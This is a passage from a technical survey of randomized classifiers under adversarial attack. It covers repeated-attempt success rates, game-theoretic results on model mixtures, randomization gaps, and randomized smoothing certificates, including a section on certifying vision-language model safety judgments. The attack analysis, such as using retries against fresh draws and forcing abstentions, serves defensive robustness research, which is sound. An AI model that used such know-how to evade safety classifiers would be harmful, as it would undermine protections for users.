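| v | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.9999 |
| w | 0.30 | below 0.0001 | 0.97 |

Input $w$ is the weakest of the three. The vote almost never misclassifies it, but at least one of ten attempts nearly always succeeds. Running a classifier many times helps the defender if the system counts votes and $p(x')$ is below 0.5, but it helps the attacker if the system acts on each output separately.

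The formula fails if the system keeps the same draw for several submissions. Suppose the mixture picks one model at the start of a session and uses it until the session ends. Sending $v$ twice works no better than sending it once, but sending $u$ and then $v$ is certain to succeed, because whichever model is in use, one of the two inputs fools it. With a fresh draw each time, the best use of two submissions is to send $v$ twice, which succeeds with probability $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. Against a fixed draw, an attacker with enough attempts can approach $V_{\text{after}}$ without learning what the draw was.

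With repeated attempts against fresh draws, an attacker's probability of succeeding at least once can exceed $V_{\text{after}}$. For example, a mixture might use a perfectly robust model with probability 0.9 and a vulnerable one with probability 0.1. An attacker who knows the draw but has only one attempt succeeds 10% of the time. An attacker who makes ten attempts without knowing the draws succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%.

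### Two classifiers with the same average

A paper that reports only the adversarial risk leaves out how error probabilities vary between inputs. For example, two classifiers can both have an adversarial risk of 0.1. On the first, the best attack on each test input causes an error with probability 0.1. On the second, the best attack always succeeds on a tenth of the inputs and never succeeds on the rest.

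| Measure, averaged over test inputs | Even classifier | Uneven classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt before the draw | 10% | 10% |
| Error probability of at least 0.5 | 0% | 10% |
| Vote over very many runs | 0% | 10% |
| At least one success in ten attempts | 65% | 10% |

The even classifier is the better choice for a system that votes, and much the worse choice for one that allows retries.

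If the adversarial risk is $a$, the average success rate within $N$ attempts lies between $a$ and $1 - (1-a)^N$. The uneven classifier gives the lower limit, because retrying doesn't help. The even one gives the upper limit, because $1 - (1-p)^N$ is a concave function of $p$, so its average is highest when all inputs have the same $p$. With an adversarial risk of 0.1, the average success rate within ten attempts is between 10% and 65%. Calculating ASR@N by putting the average success rate into $1 - (1-p)^N$ gives the upper limit, which overstates the danger whenever success rates differ between inputs, as they do between prompts for language models.

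### Definitions that compare the altered input with the original

The unaltered input is always within the budget, so $V_{\text{before}}$ is at least $p(x)$ and includes mistakes the classifier makes without any attack. Pinot and colleagues (2021) separate these mistakes from those the attack adds by writing the adversarial risk as the ordinary risk plus the increase caused by the attack.

Dbouk and Shanbhag count any perturbation that raises the error probability as adversarial, a definition that is useful for judging attack programs. They call an attack consistent if it finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists for an input that every model labels correctly. An inconsistent attack can make a mixture look safe when it isn't, and a later section describes a widely used attack that is inconsistent. Consistency is only a minimum requirement. In the three-model example, an attack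 that always returned $w$ would be consistent but would put the attacker's success at 0.3 instead of 0.6.

The 2019 risk proposed by Pinot and colleagues tolerates some inputs whose label distribution moves too far. Their 2021 paper sets a stricter requirement: a classifier is robust only if

$$D\big(M(x), M(x')\big) \le \eta \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le \varepsilon,$$

where $M(x)$ is the distribution of labels for $x$ and $D$ is a distance such as total variation.

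Suppose a classifier labels an image of a cat "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" 10% of the time. One alteration changes this to 89% and 11%. It is adversarial by Dbouk and Shanbhag's definition, although the total variation distance between the original and altered output distributions is only 0.01. Another alteration leaves "cat" at 90% but turns all the "dog" errors into "truck". This isn't adversarial by their definition, because the error probability hasn't changed, but the distance is 0.1. The change from "dog" to "truck" matters if some mistakes are more dangerous than others.

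A bound on total variation does limit the error that an attacker can add. "The label is wrong" is an event whose probability can't change by more than the total variation distance, so $p(x') \le p(x) + \eta$ for every permitted $x'$. Averaged over the test inputs, this gives

$$\text{adversarial risk} \le \text{ordinary risk} + \eta.$$

For a classifier that adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image, Pinot and colleagues prove that an $\ell_2$ change of size $\alpha$ moves the output distribution by at most $2\Phi(\alpha/2\sigma) - 1$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula measures how well one could tell the two noisy images apart, which no later processing by a network can improve. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the bound is 0.38 for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.20 for $\sigma = 1$. More noise lowers the bound but raises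 the ordinary risk, which is on the same side of the inequality.

The guarantee applies only to attacks chosen before the model is drawn. For example, a mixture might contain 100 equally likely models that all label $x$ correctly, each with its own adversarial example that fools none of the others. No permitted input moves the output distribution away from that of $x$ by more than 0.01, and the adversarial risk is 0.01, but an attacker who knows which model was drawn can use that model's adversarial example and succeed every time.

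### Probabilistic robustness

Robustness to random perturbations is a separate matter, although its name invites confusion. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of 229 trained models, define the probabilistic robustness of an input as the probability that a fixed classifier $f$ still labels it correctly after a random perturbation:

$$\text{PR}(x) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x+\delta) = y\big]$$

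Here the perturbation is random, as with sensor noise, and the classifier is usually deterministic. In an attack on a randomized classifier, the attacker chooses the perturbation, and the randomness comes from the classifier.

A figure of 99% can therefore mean two different things. If 1% of random perturbations fool a fixed classifier, its probabilistic robustness is 99%, but an attacker who finds one of those perturbations can use it successfully every time. If a randomized classifier has a 1% probability of error on every permitted input, searching cannot raise the attacker's chance of success above 1% per attempt.

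In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) connect random perturbations with deliberate attacks on a fixed classifier. They measure robustness under the least favourable distribution of perturbations in an allowed set, rather than assuming one distribution. The score lies between worst-case robustness and probabilistic robustness. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, the score equals worst-case robustness, because the least favourable choice is then the best attack. Wang and colleagues mention randomized classifiers only as related work.

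When a defence adds random noise to the image and then applies a fixed model, its error probability at $x'$ is one minus the model's probabilistic robustness at $x'$ under the same noise. But the model's robustness at the original image doesn't determine how the defence performs under attack, because the attacker will look for the permitted $x'$ where robustness is lowest.

Cardelli et al. and Wicker et al. also use the name "probabilistic robustness", but for the probability that a randomly sampled network has no adversarial example within the budget. The perturbation in their work is the worst one for the sampled network, so the term refers to $1 - V_{\text{after}}$ and not to the quantity in PRBench.

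## What theory says about random mixtures of classifiers

Mixtures are easier to analyse than most randomized classifiers because a mixture's error probability on an input is the total probability of the models that misclassify it. Theorists usually judge mixtures by adversarial risk, which assumes that the attacker has one attempt and chooses the input before a model is drawn.

The simplest useful case has two models, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that both label an input $x$ correctly. Within the perturbation budget, an altered input $u$ fools only $f_1$, another input $v$ fools only $f_2$, and no input fools both. If the defender uses either model alone, the attacker can always succeed at $x$ by submitting the input that fools it. If the defender picks each model with probability 0.5, the attacker succeeds only half the time. Uneven weights are worse for the defender. If the mixture picks $f_1$ with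 probability 0.7, the attacker submits $u$ and succeeds 70% of the time.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) compares this to matching pennies, a game in which two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, and the other if they differ. A predictable player always loses, so both do best by tossing the coin.

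### The game between classifier and attacker

The 2020 paper by Pinot and colleagues treats classification with two labels as a game of this sort. The defender chooses a classifier $h$, and the attacker chooses a rule $\phi$ that moves each input by at most $\varepsilon$. The defender wants the error rate after the attack to be low, and the attacker wants it to be high. A pair of choices is a pure Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. "Pure" means that neither player randomizes.

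The simplest form of the game can have an equilibrium, though an uninteresting one. Suppose the two classes form overlapping bell curves on a line, with the decision boundary where the curves cross. The attacker pushes every point towards the boundary as far as the budget allows, including points that can't reach it. Both curves shift towards each other by the same amount and still cross at the same place, so the defender has no reason to move the boundary.

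Pinot and colleagues consider such an attacker unrealistic. An attacker on a self-driving car would have to alter every image that the camera might ever receive, whether or not it helped. They therefore charge the attacker for making changes, so that the attacker maximizes

$$R(h,\phi) - \lambda\,\Omega(\phi), \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1,$$

where $R(h,\phi)$ is the error rate under attack. The penalty $\Omega$ is either the share of inputs that the attacker moves or the average distance that the attacker moves them.

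With either penalty, the attacker moves only the correctly labelled inputs that can reach or cross the boundary. This leaves a band of width $\varepsilon$ on each side of the boundary with no inputs of the class that $h$ predicts there. The defender's best reply is to swap the labels inside both bands, and then the old attack is no longer the best one. Pinot and colleagues prove that the game has no pure equilibrium for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

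They conclude that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack. But a game with no equilibrium can still have a best deterministic classifier, the one with the lowest worst-case loss. A defender who has to commit first would choose it.

Their second theorem compares deterministic classifiers with mixtures. Take any classifier $h_1$, let $\phi$ be the best attack on it, and let $h_2$ be the best reply to $\phi$. Now mix the two, using $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is less than 1 but greater than both $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, the mixture has a strictly lower penalized risk than $h_1$ when each faces its own best attack. The theorem makes several assumptions:

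- There are two labels, and either label can occur anywhere in the input space.
- Each deterministic classifier takes its label from the sign of a continuous function.
- The attacker does not randomize, and pays the penalty described above.

To see where the improvement comes from, suppose $h_2$ differs from $h_1$ only inside the band, where it swaps the labels. The table gives the attacker's best payoff from a single input, after any penalty. It uses the penalty on the share of inputs moved, with $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.85$.

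| Position of the input | Against $h_1$ | Against the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct side of the boundary, within $\varepsilon$ | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Correct side, farther away | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong side, within $\varepsilon$ | 1 | 0.85 |
| Wrong side, farther away | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the attacker can push the input across the boundary, but this now fools only $h_1$, so the net gain is $0.85 - 0.2 = 0.65$. In the second row, the attacker could push some inputs into the band, where $h_2$ is wrong, but leaves them alone because the gain of 0.15 is smaller than the penalty of 0.2. The penalty therefore protects the mixture from attacks on its weaker member.

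In this case, the improvement at any input is at most $1-\alpha$, and the theorem's conditions require $1-\alpha$ to be smaller than $\lambda$. The guaranteed benefit therefore goes to zero as the penalty $\lambda$ does.

Pinot and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium exists when both sides may randomize. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, published a year later, proved that such a mixed equilibrium does exist. In the two-model example, the defender tosses a fair coin to choose between $f_1$ and $f_2$, and the attacker tosses another to choose between $u$ and $v$. Each then wins half the time, and neither can do better by switching to another of these options.

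An equilibrium in randomized strategies doesn't show that deterministic classifiers do worse. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite a proof by Pydi and Jog that, with two labels, deterministic classifiers can come as close as one likes to the lowest possible adversarial risk.

### When a mixture beats every one of its members

Whether mixing helps depends first on what the models have in common. If a mixture uses model $f_i$ with probability $\alpha_i$, its adversarial risk is

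$$R(C) = \sum_i \alpha_i R(f_i) \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{before}}\big].$$

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove this and call the difference in brackets the matching penny gap. The formula holds because, averaged over the test inputs, $V_{\text{after}}$ equals the weighted average of the models' own risks and $V_{\text{before}}$ equals the mixture's risk. A mixture therefore improves on its members' weighted average risk by exactly the amount the defender gains by hiding the draw.

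The mixture has lower risk than every one of its members only if the expected gap is larger than the difference between the members' average risk and the lowest risk among them. A smaller positive gap means the mixture beats the average member, but a defender would rather use the best one.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work this out fully for two models. Let $P$ be the probability that a test input is like the one in the two-model example, where the attacker can fool either model but not both at once. With weights $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$, the risk is

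$$\alpha R(f_1) + (1-\alpha)R(f_2) - P\min(\alpha,\,1-\alpha).$$

This expression is linear in $\alpha$ on each side of $\alpha = 1/2$, so its lowest value is at 0, 1/2 or 1. The even mixture beats both models exactly when $P > |R(f_1) - R(f_2)|$. Otherwise the defender should use the better model alone. If the models have risks of 0.5 and 0.6 and $P$ is 0.2, the even mixture has a risk of 0.45. If $P$ is 0.05, the mixture's risk is 0.525, so the first model alone is better. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that $P$ is hard to make large in practice, because an altered input that fools one network often fools another.

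Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an example with linear classifiers, which divide the plane with a straight line. One of the four possible inputs has label 1 and probability 1/2, and the other three have label 0 and probability 1/6 each. The lowest adversarial risk that any linear classifier achieves is 1/3. Two linear classifiers achieve this risk. Both are safe at the input with label 1, and each fails at a different input with label 0. At the third input with label 0, the attacker can fool either classifier, but not both at once. So $P = 1/6$, and the even mixture has a risk of $\tfrac12\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac13-\tfrac16\right) = \tfrac14$, lower than that of any linear classifier.

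The gain from mixing can vary widely. In another of their examples, the data consist of a single input surrounded by infinitely many linear classifiers, one for each direction, whose boundaries just touch the edge of the perturbation budget. The attacker can fool each classifier at exactly one point, and that point is different for every classifier. Each classifier has an adversarial risk of 1, yet a mixture spread evenly over all directions has a risk of 0. Mixing gains nothing, however, when the classifiers' class-1 regions are nested, each a wider version of the last, because whenever an attacker can fool each of two such classifiers at an input, one altered input fools both.

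### Turning a two-label mixture into a deterministic classifier

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also prove that, with two labels, for every randomized classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the randomized classifier $C$ gives $x$ the label 1. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $g_t$ be the classifier that outputs 1 when $q(x) > t$ and 0 otherwise.

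Suppose the correct label is 0. The attacker's best success rate against $C$ is the highest value of $q$ within the budget. The attacker can fool $g_t$ exactly when that highest value exceeds $t$. If we pick $t$ uniformly at random, this happens with a probability equal to the highest value of $q$, so on average over $t$ the attacker does equally well against $g_t$ and $C$. The same reasoning works for inputs with label 1, using $1-q$ in place of $q$. Averaging over the test inputs gives

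$$R(C) = \int_0^1 R(g_t)\,dt \;\ge\; \min_t R(g_t).$$

An average can't be lower than all of the numbers in it, so at least one $g_t$ has a risk no higher than that of $C$. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove the equality when $q$ is continuous or takes finitely many values, which covers every mixture of finitely many models. For other classifiers they prove that $R(C)$ is at least the integral, which is enough for the same conclusion.

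For a mixture, $g_t$ is a weighted vote that outputs 1 when the models outputting 1 have a total weight above $t$. In the two-model example, suppose the correct label is 1. Then $q$ is 1/2 at both $u$ and $v$, because one of the two models wrongly outputs 0 at each. If $t$ is below 1/2, $g_t$ labels both inputs correctly and the attacker never wins. Otherwise, it labels both incorrectly and the attacker always wins. Averaged over thresholds, the attacker's success rate is 1/2, the same as against the mixture.

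If the correct label is 0, the good and bad thresholds are swapped. On data with equal numbers of such inputs from both classes, every threshold has a risk of 1/2, the same as the mixture. The theorem guarantees a deterministic classifier that is no worse than the mixture, but not necessarily a better one.

In the linear example, a better deterministic classifier exists. Thresholding the even mixture gives two deterministic classifiers, one that outputs 1 if either model does and one that outputs 1 only if both do.

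| Classifier | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| Best linear classifier | 1/3 |
| Even mixture of two linear classifiers | 1/4 |
| Outputs 1 if either model does | 1/2 |
| Outputs 1 only if both models do | 0 |

The last classifier is perfectly robust on these data, but it isn't linear, because its class-1 region is a wedge between two lines. It beats the mixture, which in turn beats every linear classifier. Much of the apparent conflict in the literature arises because different theorems compare mixtures with different sets of deterministic classifiers.

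A corollary is that mixtures of classifiers from a family gain nothing over the best single members if all unions and intersections of the members' class-1 regions are also class-1 regions of members. The family of all measurable classifiers, which theorists often work with, has this property, but the family of linear classifiers doesn't. Engineers have to choose from a limited family, such as the networks of a given size that they can train, so a mixture may still be the best classifier they can build.

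The 2020 theorem lets a mixture beat any given classifier with a continuous decision function, which is a very broad family. Its result differs from that of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues because it penalizes the attacker for moving inputs and they do not. In the earlier example with equal numbers of two-model inputs from both classes, suppose the attacker loses 0.2 for each input moved. An attack on the mixture works half the time, so it scores $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ on average. Each $g_t$ is vulnerable on half the inputs, where an attack scores $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$, and safe on the rest, where the attacker does nothing and scores 0. The attacker therefore averages 0.4 against each $g_t$, so the mixture now beats every threshold.

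More generally, the penalized risk of a mixture is never higher than the average penalized risk of its thresholds. This follows from the definitions, though neither paper states it. An attacker incurs the full penalty for attacking a mixture even though the attack may fail, but incurs it against a deterministic classifier only when success is certain. Whether the 2020 theorem matters for a real system therefore depends on whether attackers face a penalty comparable to the value of a success, which is probably not the case for someone altering images on their own computer.

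### More than two labels

The threshold argument describes the classifier's output with a single number, $q(x)$. With three or more labels, the output is a list of probabilities, and the result fails. In an appendix, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues discuss a counterexample from earlier work with three inputs, each with its own label. The regions that the attacker can reach from each input overlap in pairs, but no point lies in all three. The best deterministic classifier has an adversarial risk of 2/3, while a mixture of six deterministic classifiers has a risk of 1/2.

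Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, ask which data make this possible. They consider data with finitely many possible inputs and compare the lowest risk among all deterministic classifiers with the lowest risk among all randomized ones. The difference is the randomization gap.

Their method represents the data as a conflict hypergraph, a structure that they take from *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023). Each possible input is a vertex. A group of inputs with different labels forms a hyperedge if the attacker can move all of them to the same point. Let $r_i$ be the probability of a correct label that the classifier can guarantee at input $i$ under attack. At a point that the attacker can reach from every input in a group, the label probabilities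 add up to 1, so

$$\sum_{i \in e} r_i \le 1 \quad \text{for every hyperedge } e.$$

The best classifier maximizes the average of the $r_i$ under these constraints. If the classifier must be deterministic, each $r_i$ is 0 or 1, and finding the best one is a set packing problem. Randomization allows each $r_i$ to take any value from 0 to 1, so the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

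Randomization lowers the risk when five inputs form a ring and each conflicts only with its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can't protect two neighbouring inputs at once, so it protects at most two of the five, and its risk is at least 3/5. A randomized classifier can choose evenly between the two labels wherever neighbouring regions overlap, which guarantees $r_i = 1/2$ for every input and a risk of 1/2. It can't do better, because adding the five constraints gives $2\sum r_i \le 5$. The table lists this and other arrangements, all with equally likely inputs that have different labels.

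| Arrangement of inputs | Best deterministic risk | Best randomized risk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, overlapping only in pairs | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Five in a ring | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Three with a common overlap, and a fourth that overlaps one of them | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| $K$, every pair overlapping but no three | $1 - 1/K$ | 1/2 | $1/2 - 1/K$ |

In the last arrangement, the gap approaches 1/2 as the number of labels grows. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also construct data with many inputs per label for which the gap is close to 1/2.

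They prove that a gap requires at least one of two patterns. In the first, every two inputs in a group have overlapping regions, but no point lies in all the regions, as in the triangle. In the second, the graph of pairwise conflicts contains either a ring of inputs, odd in number and at least five, with no conflicts between non-neighbors, or the complement of such a ring, in which the conflicting and non-conflicting pairs are swapped. These patterns make a gap possible but don't guarantee one, since the gap also depends on how likely each input is. Deciding whether the gap reaches a given size is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method.

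With two labels, neither pattern can occur, which agrees with the threshold argument. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the usual one in benchmarks, only the pattern in the conflict graph can occur, because the regions are boxes with parallel sides, and such boxes always share a point if every pair of them overlaps.

The 2025 results concern ideal classifiers, built with exact knowledge of the data distribution. If no two inputs with different labels are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, there are no conflicts, and a deterministic classifier can already achieve a risk of 0. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues don't measure how often conflicts occur in real image datasets, so an engineer can't use their theorems to predict how much a mixture would help on photographs.

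### Limits set by the members' own risks

An engineer who has already trained some models can bound the risk of a mixture without knowing anything about how their weaknesses overlap. Order the $M$ models by adversarial risk, from lowest to highest, and write $\eta_k$ for the $k$-th. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove in their 2023 paper that, for any choice of weights,

$$\min_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{k} \;\le\; R(C) \;\le\; \eta_M.$$

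The lower limit describes the ideal case, in which the models never share a fooling input. A mixture of four models with a risk of 0.6 each could at best have a risk of 0.15. Adding a very weak model achieves little, and if the second of two models has more than twice the risk of the first, the first is always better alone than in a mixture of the two.

Dbouk and Shanbhag apply this to the defence that Pinot and colleagues built from their 2020 theorem. That defence trains the second model without any protection, and Dbouk and Shanbhag put that model's adversarial risk at 1. The mixture's risk must then be at least 1/2 or the first model's risk, whichever is smaller. The 2020 paper reports 42% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 for an adversarially trained model and 55% for the mixture. The limit allows the mixture at most 50%, so the paper's attack on it probably missed many adversarial examples.

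By the matching penny formula, a mixture's risk can't exceed the weighted average of its members' risks, so a mixture is never worse than its worst member. A defender with several equally robust models can therefore choose among them at random without increasing this risk.

Deterministic averaging has no such guarantee. This common way to combine networks adds up their scores for each label and outputs the label with the highest total. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, and two models whose scores don't change under any perturbation within the budget. The table gives each model's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one, so a negative number means an error.

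| Input | Model 1 | Model 2 | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | +1 | −4 |
| B | +1 | −5 | −4 |

Each model gets one input wrong, so each has a risk of 1/2, and so does any mixture of them. Adding the models' scores gets both inputs wrong, for a risk of 1, because on each input the wrong model's score is larger in magnitude than the correct model's. This doesn't contradict the threshold argument, which applies to thresholds on a count of the models' labels, not on the sum of their scores. Some threshold on that count still does at least as well as the mixture here.

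Dbouk and Shanbhag say this doesn't make averaging inherently more vulnerable. Averaging does take more computation, because every model has to process every input, while a mixture runs only one model per input. In their tests on CIFAR-10, mixtures came within about half a percentage point of the robust accuracy of deterministic ensembles, using a quarter to half of the computation.

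## Majority votes that turn a random classifier into a nearly fixed one

The threshold argument turns a randomized classifier into a deterministic one, but it requires the exact probability of each label, which nobody can compute for a large neural network with noisy inputs. An engineer can instead run the network many times and take a majority vote, which is almost deterministic.

The best-known defence of this kind is randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from an ordinary base classifier $f$. Their smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give after Gaussian noise $z$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ has disturbed every colour value:

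$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr_z\big[f(x+z) = c\big], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Each probability in this formula is a fixed number, so $g$ always gives the same label for the same input, leaving aside exact ties. Therefore $g$ has a fixed set of adversarial examples in the standard sense.

### The certified radius

Cohen and colleagues prove that this set has no members close to $x$ if the vote at $x$ is clear enough. Write $p_A$ for the probability that $f$ gives the noisy $x$ its most common label $c_A$, and suppose we know that $p_A$ is at least $\underline{p_A}$, a number above 1/2. Then $g$ also returns $c_A$ for every input whose $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ is less than

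$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If $c_A$ is the correct label, $p_A$ is one minus the error probability of a single noisy run.

To see why this holds, note that an attacker who shifts the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$ too. We know only that $f$ outputs $c_A$ on a share $\underline{p_A}$ of the original cloud, so we have to allow for the $f$ that loses the most votes from the shift. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, the worst $f$ divides the input space with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$ and outputs $c_A$ only on the side the cloud is leaving. After the shift, this $f$ still outputs $c_A$ with probability

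$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big),$$

which is above 1/2 exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < R$. Any other $f$ does at least as well.

The proof assumes nothing about how $f$ works, so it applies to networks of any size. It also gives the largest radius that can be certified from $\underline{p_A}$ alone, because the actual $f$ could be the worst classifier consistent with $\underline{p_A}$. The total variation bound for Gaussian noise gives a smaller radius. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\underline{p_A} = 0.9$, it guarantees that $c_A$ keeps the majority up to a distance of 0.52, while the formula for $R$ gives 0.64.

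Adversarial examples can exist beyond $R$, but the theorem doesn't imply that they do. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson, 2023) reports that Cohen and colleagues' own attack on ImageNet found one within $1.5R$ with probability 0.17, and within $2R$ with probability 0.53.

More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognize. With $\sigma = 0.25$, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With $\sigma = 0.5$, it labelled 57% correctly, and 37% with a radius of at least 1.

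### Estimating the vote from finitely many draws

Cohen and colleagues have to estimate $p_A$. Their certification procedure uses 100 draws to guess the top label and then 100,000 new draws to count how often $f$ returns it. The procedure calculates a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$ from this count. If the bound is above 1/2, it calculates and returns the radius; otherwise it abstains. The probability that it returns a radius within which $g$ changes its label is at most $\alpha$, which they set to 0.001.

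In the best case, all $n$ draws agree. If $p_A$ were below $\alpha^{1/n}$, such agreement would have probability less than $\alpha$, so $\alpha^{1/n}$ is the lower bound on $p_A$. For 100,000 draws it is about 0.99993, which gives a radius of $3.81\sigma$, or 1.91 with $\sigma = 0.5$. The table gives the certified radius for other numbers of draws, with the same $\sigma$ and $\alpha$.

| Draws | Radius if all agree | Radius if 90% agree |
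|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 |

Even if $f$ gave every image the same label, 100,000 draws couldn't certify a radius above 1.91. A radius of $5\sigma$, or 2.5, would take about 24 million unanimous draws. The standard $\ell_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10 allows every colour value to change by 8/255, which can move an image an $\ell_2$ distance of up to 1.74. Covering that budget at this noise level therefore requires near-unanimous votes.

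The limit $\alpha$ applies to each certificate separately. Someone who certifies 10,000 images at $\alpha = 0.001$ could expect up to ten false certificates. The actual number is probably lower, since $g$ may be robust within a radius even when the estimate used to compute that radius was too high.

A certificate describes $g$, but a deployed system has to estimate the vote from new random draws for each image. Cohen and colleagues do this with a second procedure that uses fewer draws and returns the leading label only if its lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be due to chance. It returns a label other than $g$'s with probability at most $\alpha$, but it may abstain. On ordinary ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

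So the deployed classifier is still randomized, with abstention as an extra output. Suppose an attacker finds an image just inside $R$ for which $f$ gives the correct label with probability 0.51 and one wrong label with probability 0.49. The ideal classifier $g$ gets this image right. With 1,000 draws, the procedure abstains about 99.6% of the time. A system that always returned the leading label would vary between runs and be wrong on about a quarter of them.

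Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can force abstentions in this way. How much that matters depends on the system. A spam filter can pass doubtful messages to a person, but a self-driving car needs a classification of what is in front of it.

It seems worth certifying a smaller radius to leave some margin in the vote. The formula for the worst $f$ shows how much smaller it has to be, because the label $c_A$ keeps a probability of at least $\Phi((R-r)/\sigma)$ at a distance $r$ from $x$. With $R = 1.91$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, reducing the radius by only 0.13, to 1.78, guarantees $c_A$ a probability of at least 0.6 for every image within it. With 1,000 draws, the classifier then abstains on only about one run in a thousand.

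### Certifying with fewer draws

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image on a GPU. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying a set of 50,000 images takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that 100 to 1,000 times fewer draws are enough, with minimal loss. The table supports this for images with a clear but not overwhelming majority. If 90% of draws agree, cutting the number of draws from 100,000 to 1,000 reduces the radius only from 0.63 to 0.56. If all draws agree, the same cut reduces it from 1.91 to 1.23, and cutting to 100 draws reduces it to 0.75, which is hard to call a minimal loss. The overall loss therefore depends on how many images have near-unanimous votes and how large a radius the user needs.

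Seferis and colleagues want cheap certificates because they apply smoothing to models that take an image and a text prompt and write an answer, where each draw means generating a whole answer. A second model acts as judge and sorts the answers into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless". If the judge errs with probability $e < 1/2$ in either direction, and $q$ is the lower bound calculated from its verdicts, then the corrected bound is

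$$\underline{p_A} = \frac{q - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $e = 0.05$, the corrected bound is 0.94. Symmetric errors pull the observed share towards 1/2, so the correction always raises a bound that is above 1/2. It is then safe to ignore the judge's errors and use $q$, but only if the errors are symmetric. A judge that labels 10% of harmful answers harmless and makes no other mistakes would label 55% of answers harmless when the true share is 50%. Seferis and colleagues keep the text fixed, so the certificate covers only changes to the image.

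*RRISE* replaces the draws for each new image with a trained network that predicts the smoothed label probabilities. It converts these predictions into radii through conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to measure how reliable the predictions are. Conformal guarantees generally hold on average over inputs that resemble the calibration examples, which is weaker than a separate limit of $\alpha$ for each image.

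Using the votes more efficiently also helps. The simple formula for $R$ treats all other labels as one opponent, so it certifies nothing when $p_A$ is below 1/2. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) discusses a radius based on the two most probable labels, which Cohen and colleagues' general theorem also allows:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \Phi^{-1}(\overline{p_B})\big)$$

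Here $\overline{p_B}$ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. If the bounds are 0.45 and 0.2 and $\sigma = 0.5$, we can certify a radius of 0.18 instead of none.

### Storing the random choices

A defender can also stop making fresh draws. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* does this by taking every majority vote over the same $t$ stored draws.

The stored draws have to work even against an attacker who knows them. The limit $\alpha$ in Cohen and colleagues' procedures doesn't cover this, because it applies to an input chosen independently of the draws. The majority vote of these particular draws may be wrong on at least one of the permitted altered inputs. In the derandomization theorem, $t$ is large enough to rule this out for nearly all test inputs that the randomized classifier handles well.

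The theorem requires that the attacker chooses from a finite set $A(x)$ of permitted inputs. Pick a margin $\gamma$ between 0 and 1/2 and a small failure probability $\beta$. Let $s(\gamma)$ be the share of test inputs on which the best attack before the draw succeeds with probability $1/2 - \gamma$ or more. If

$$t = \frac{100}{\gamma^2}\log\frac{|A(x)|}{\beta},$$

then with probability at least $1-\beta$ over the choice of stored draws,

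$$\text{adversarial risk of the stored vote} \;\le\; s(\gamma) + \beta.$$

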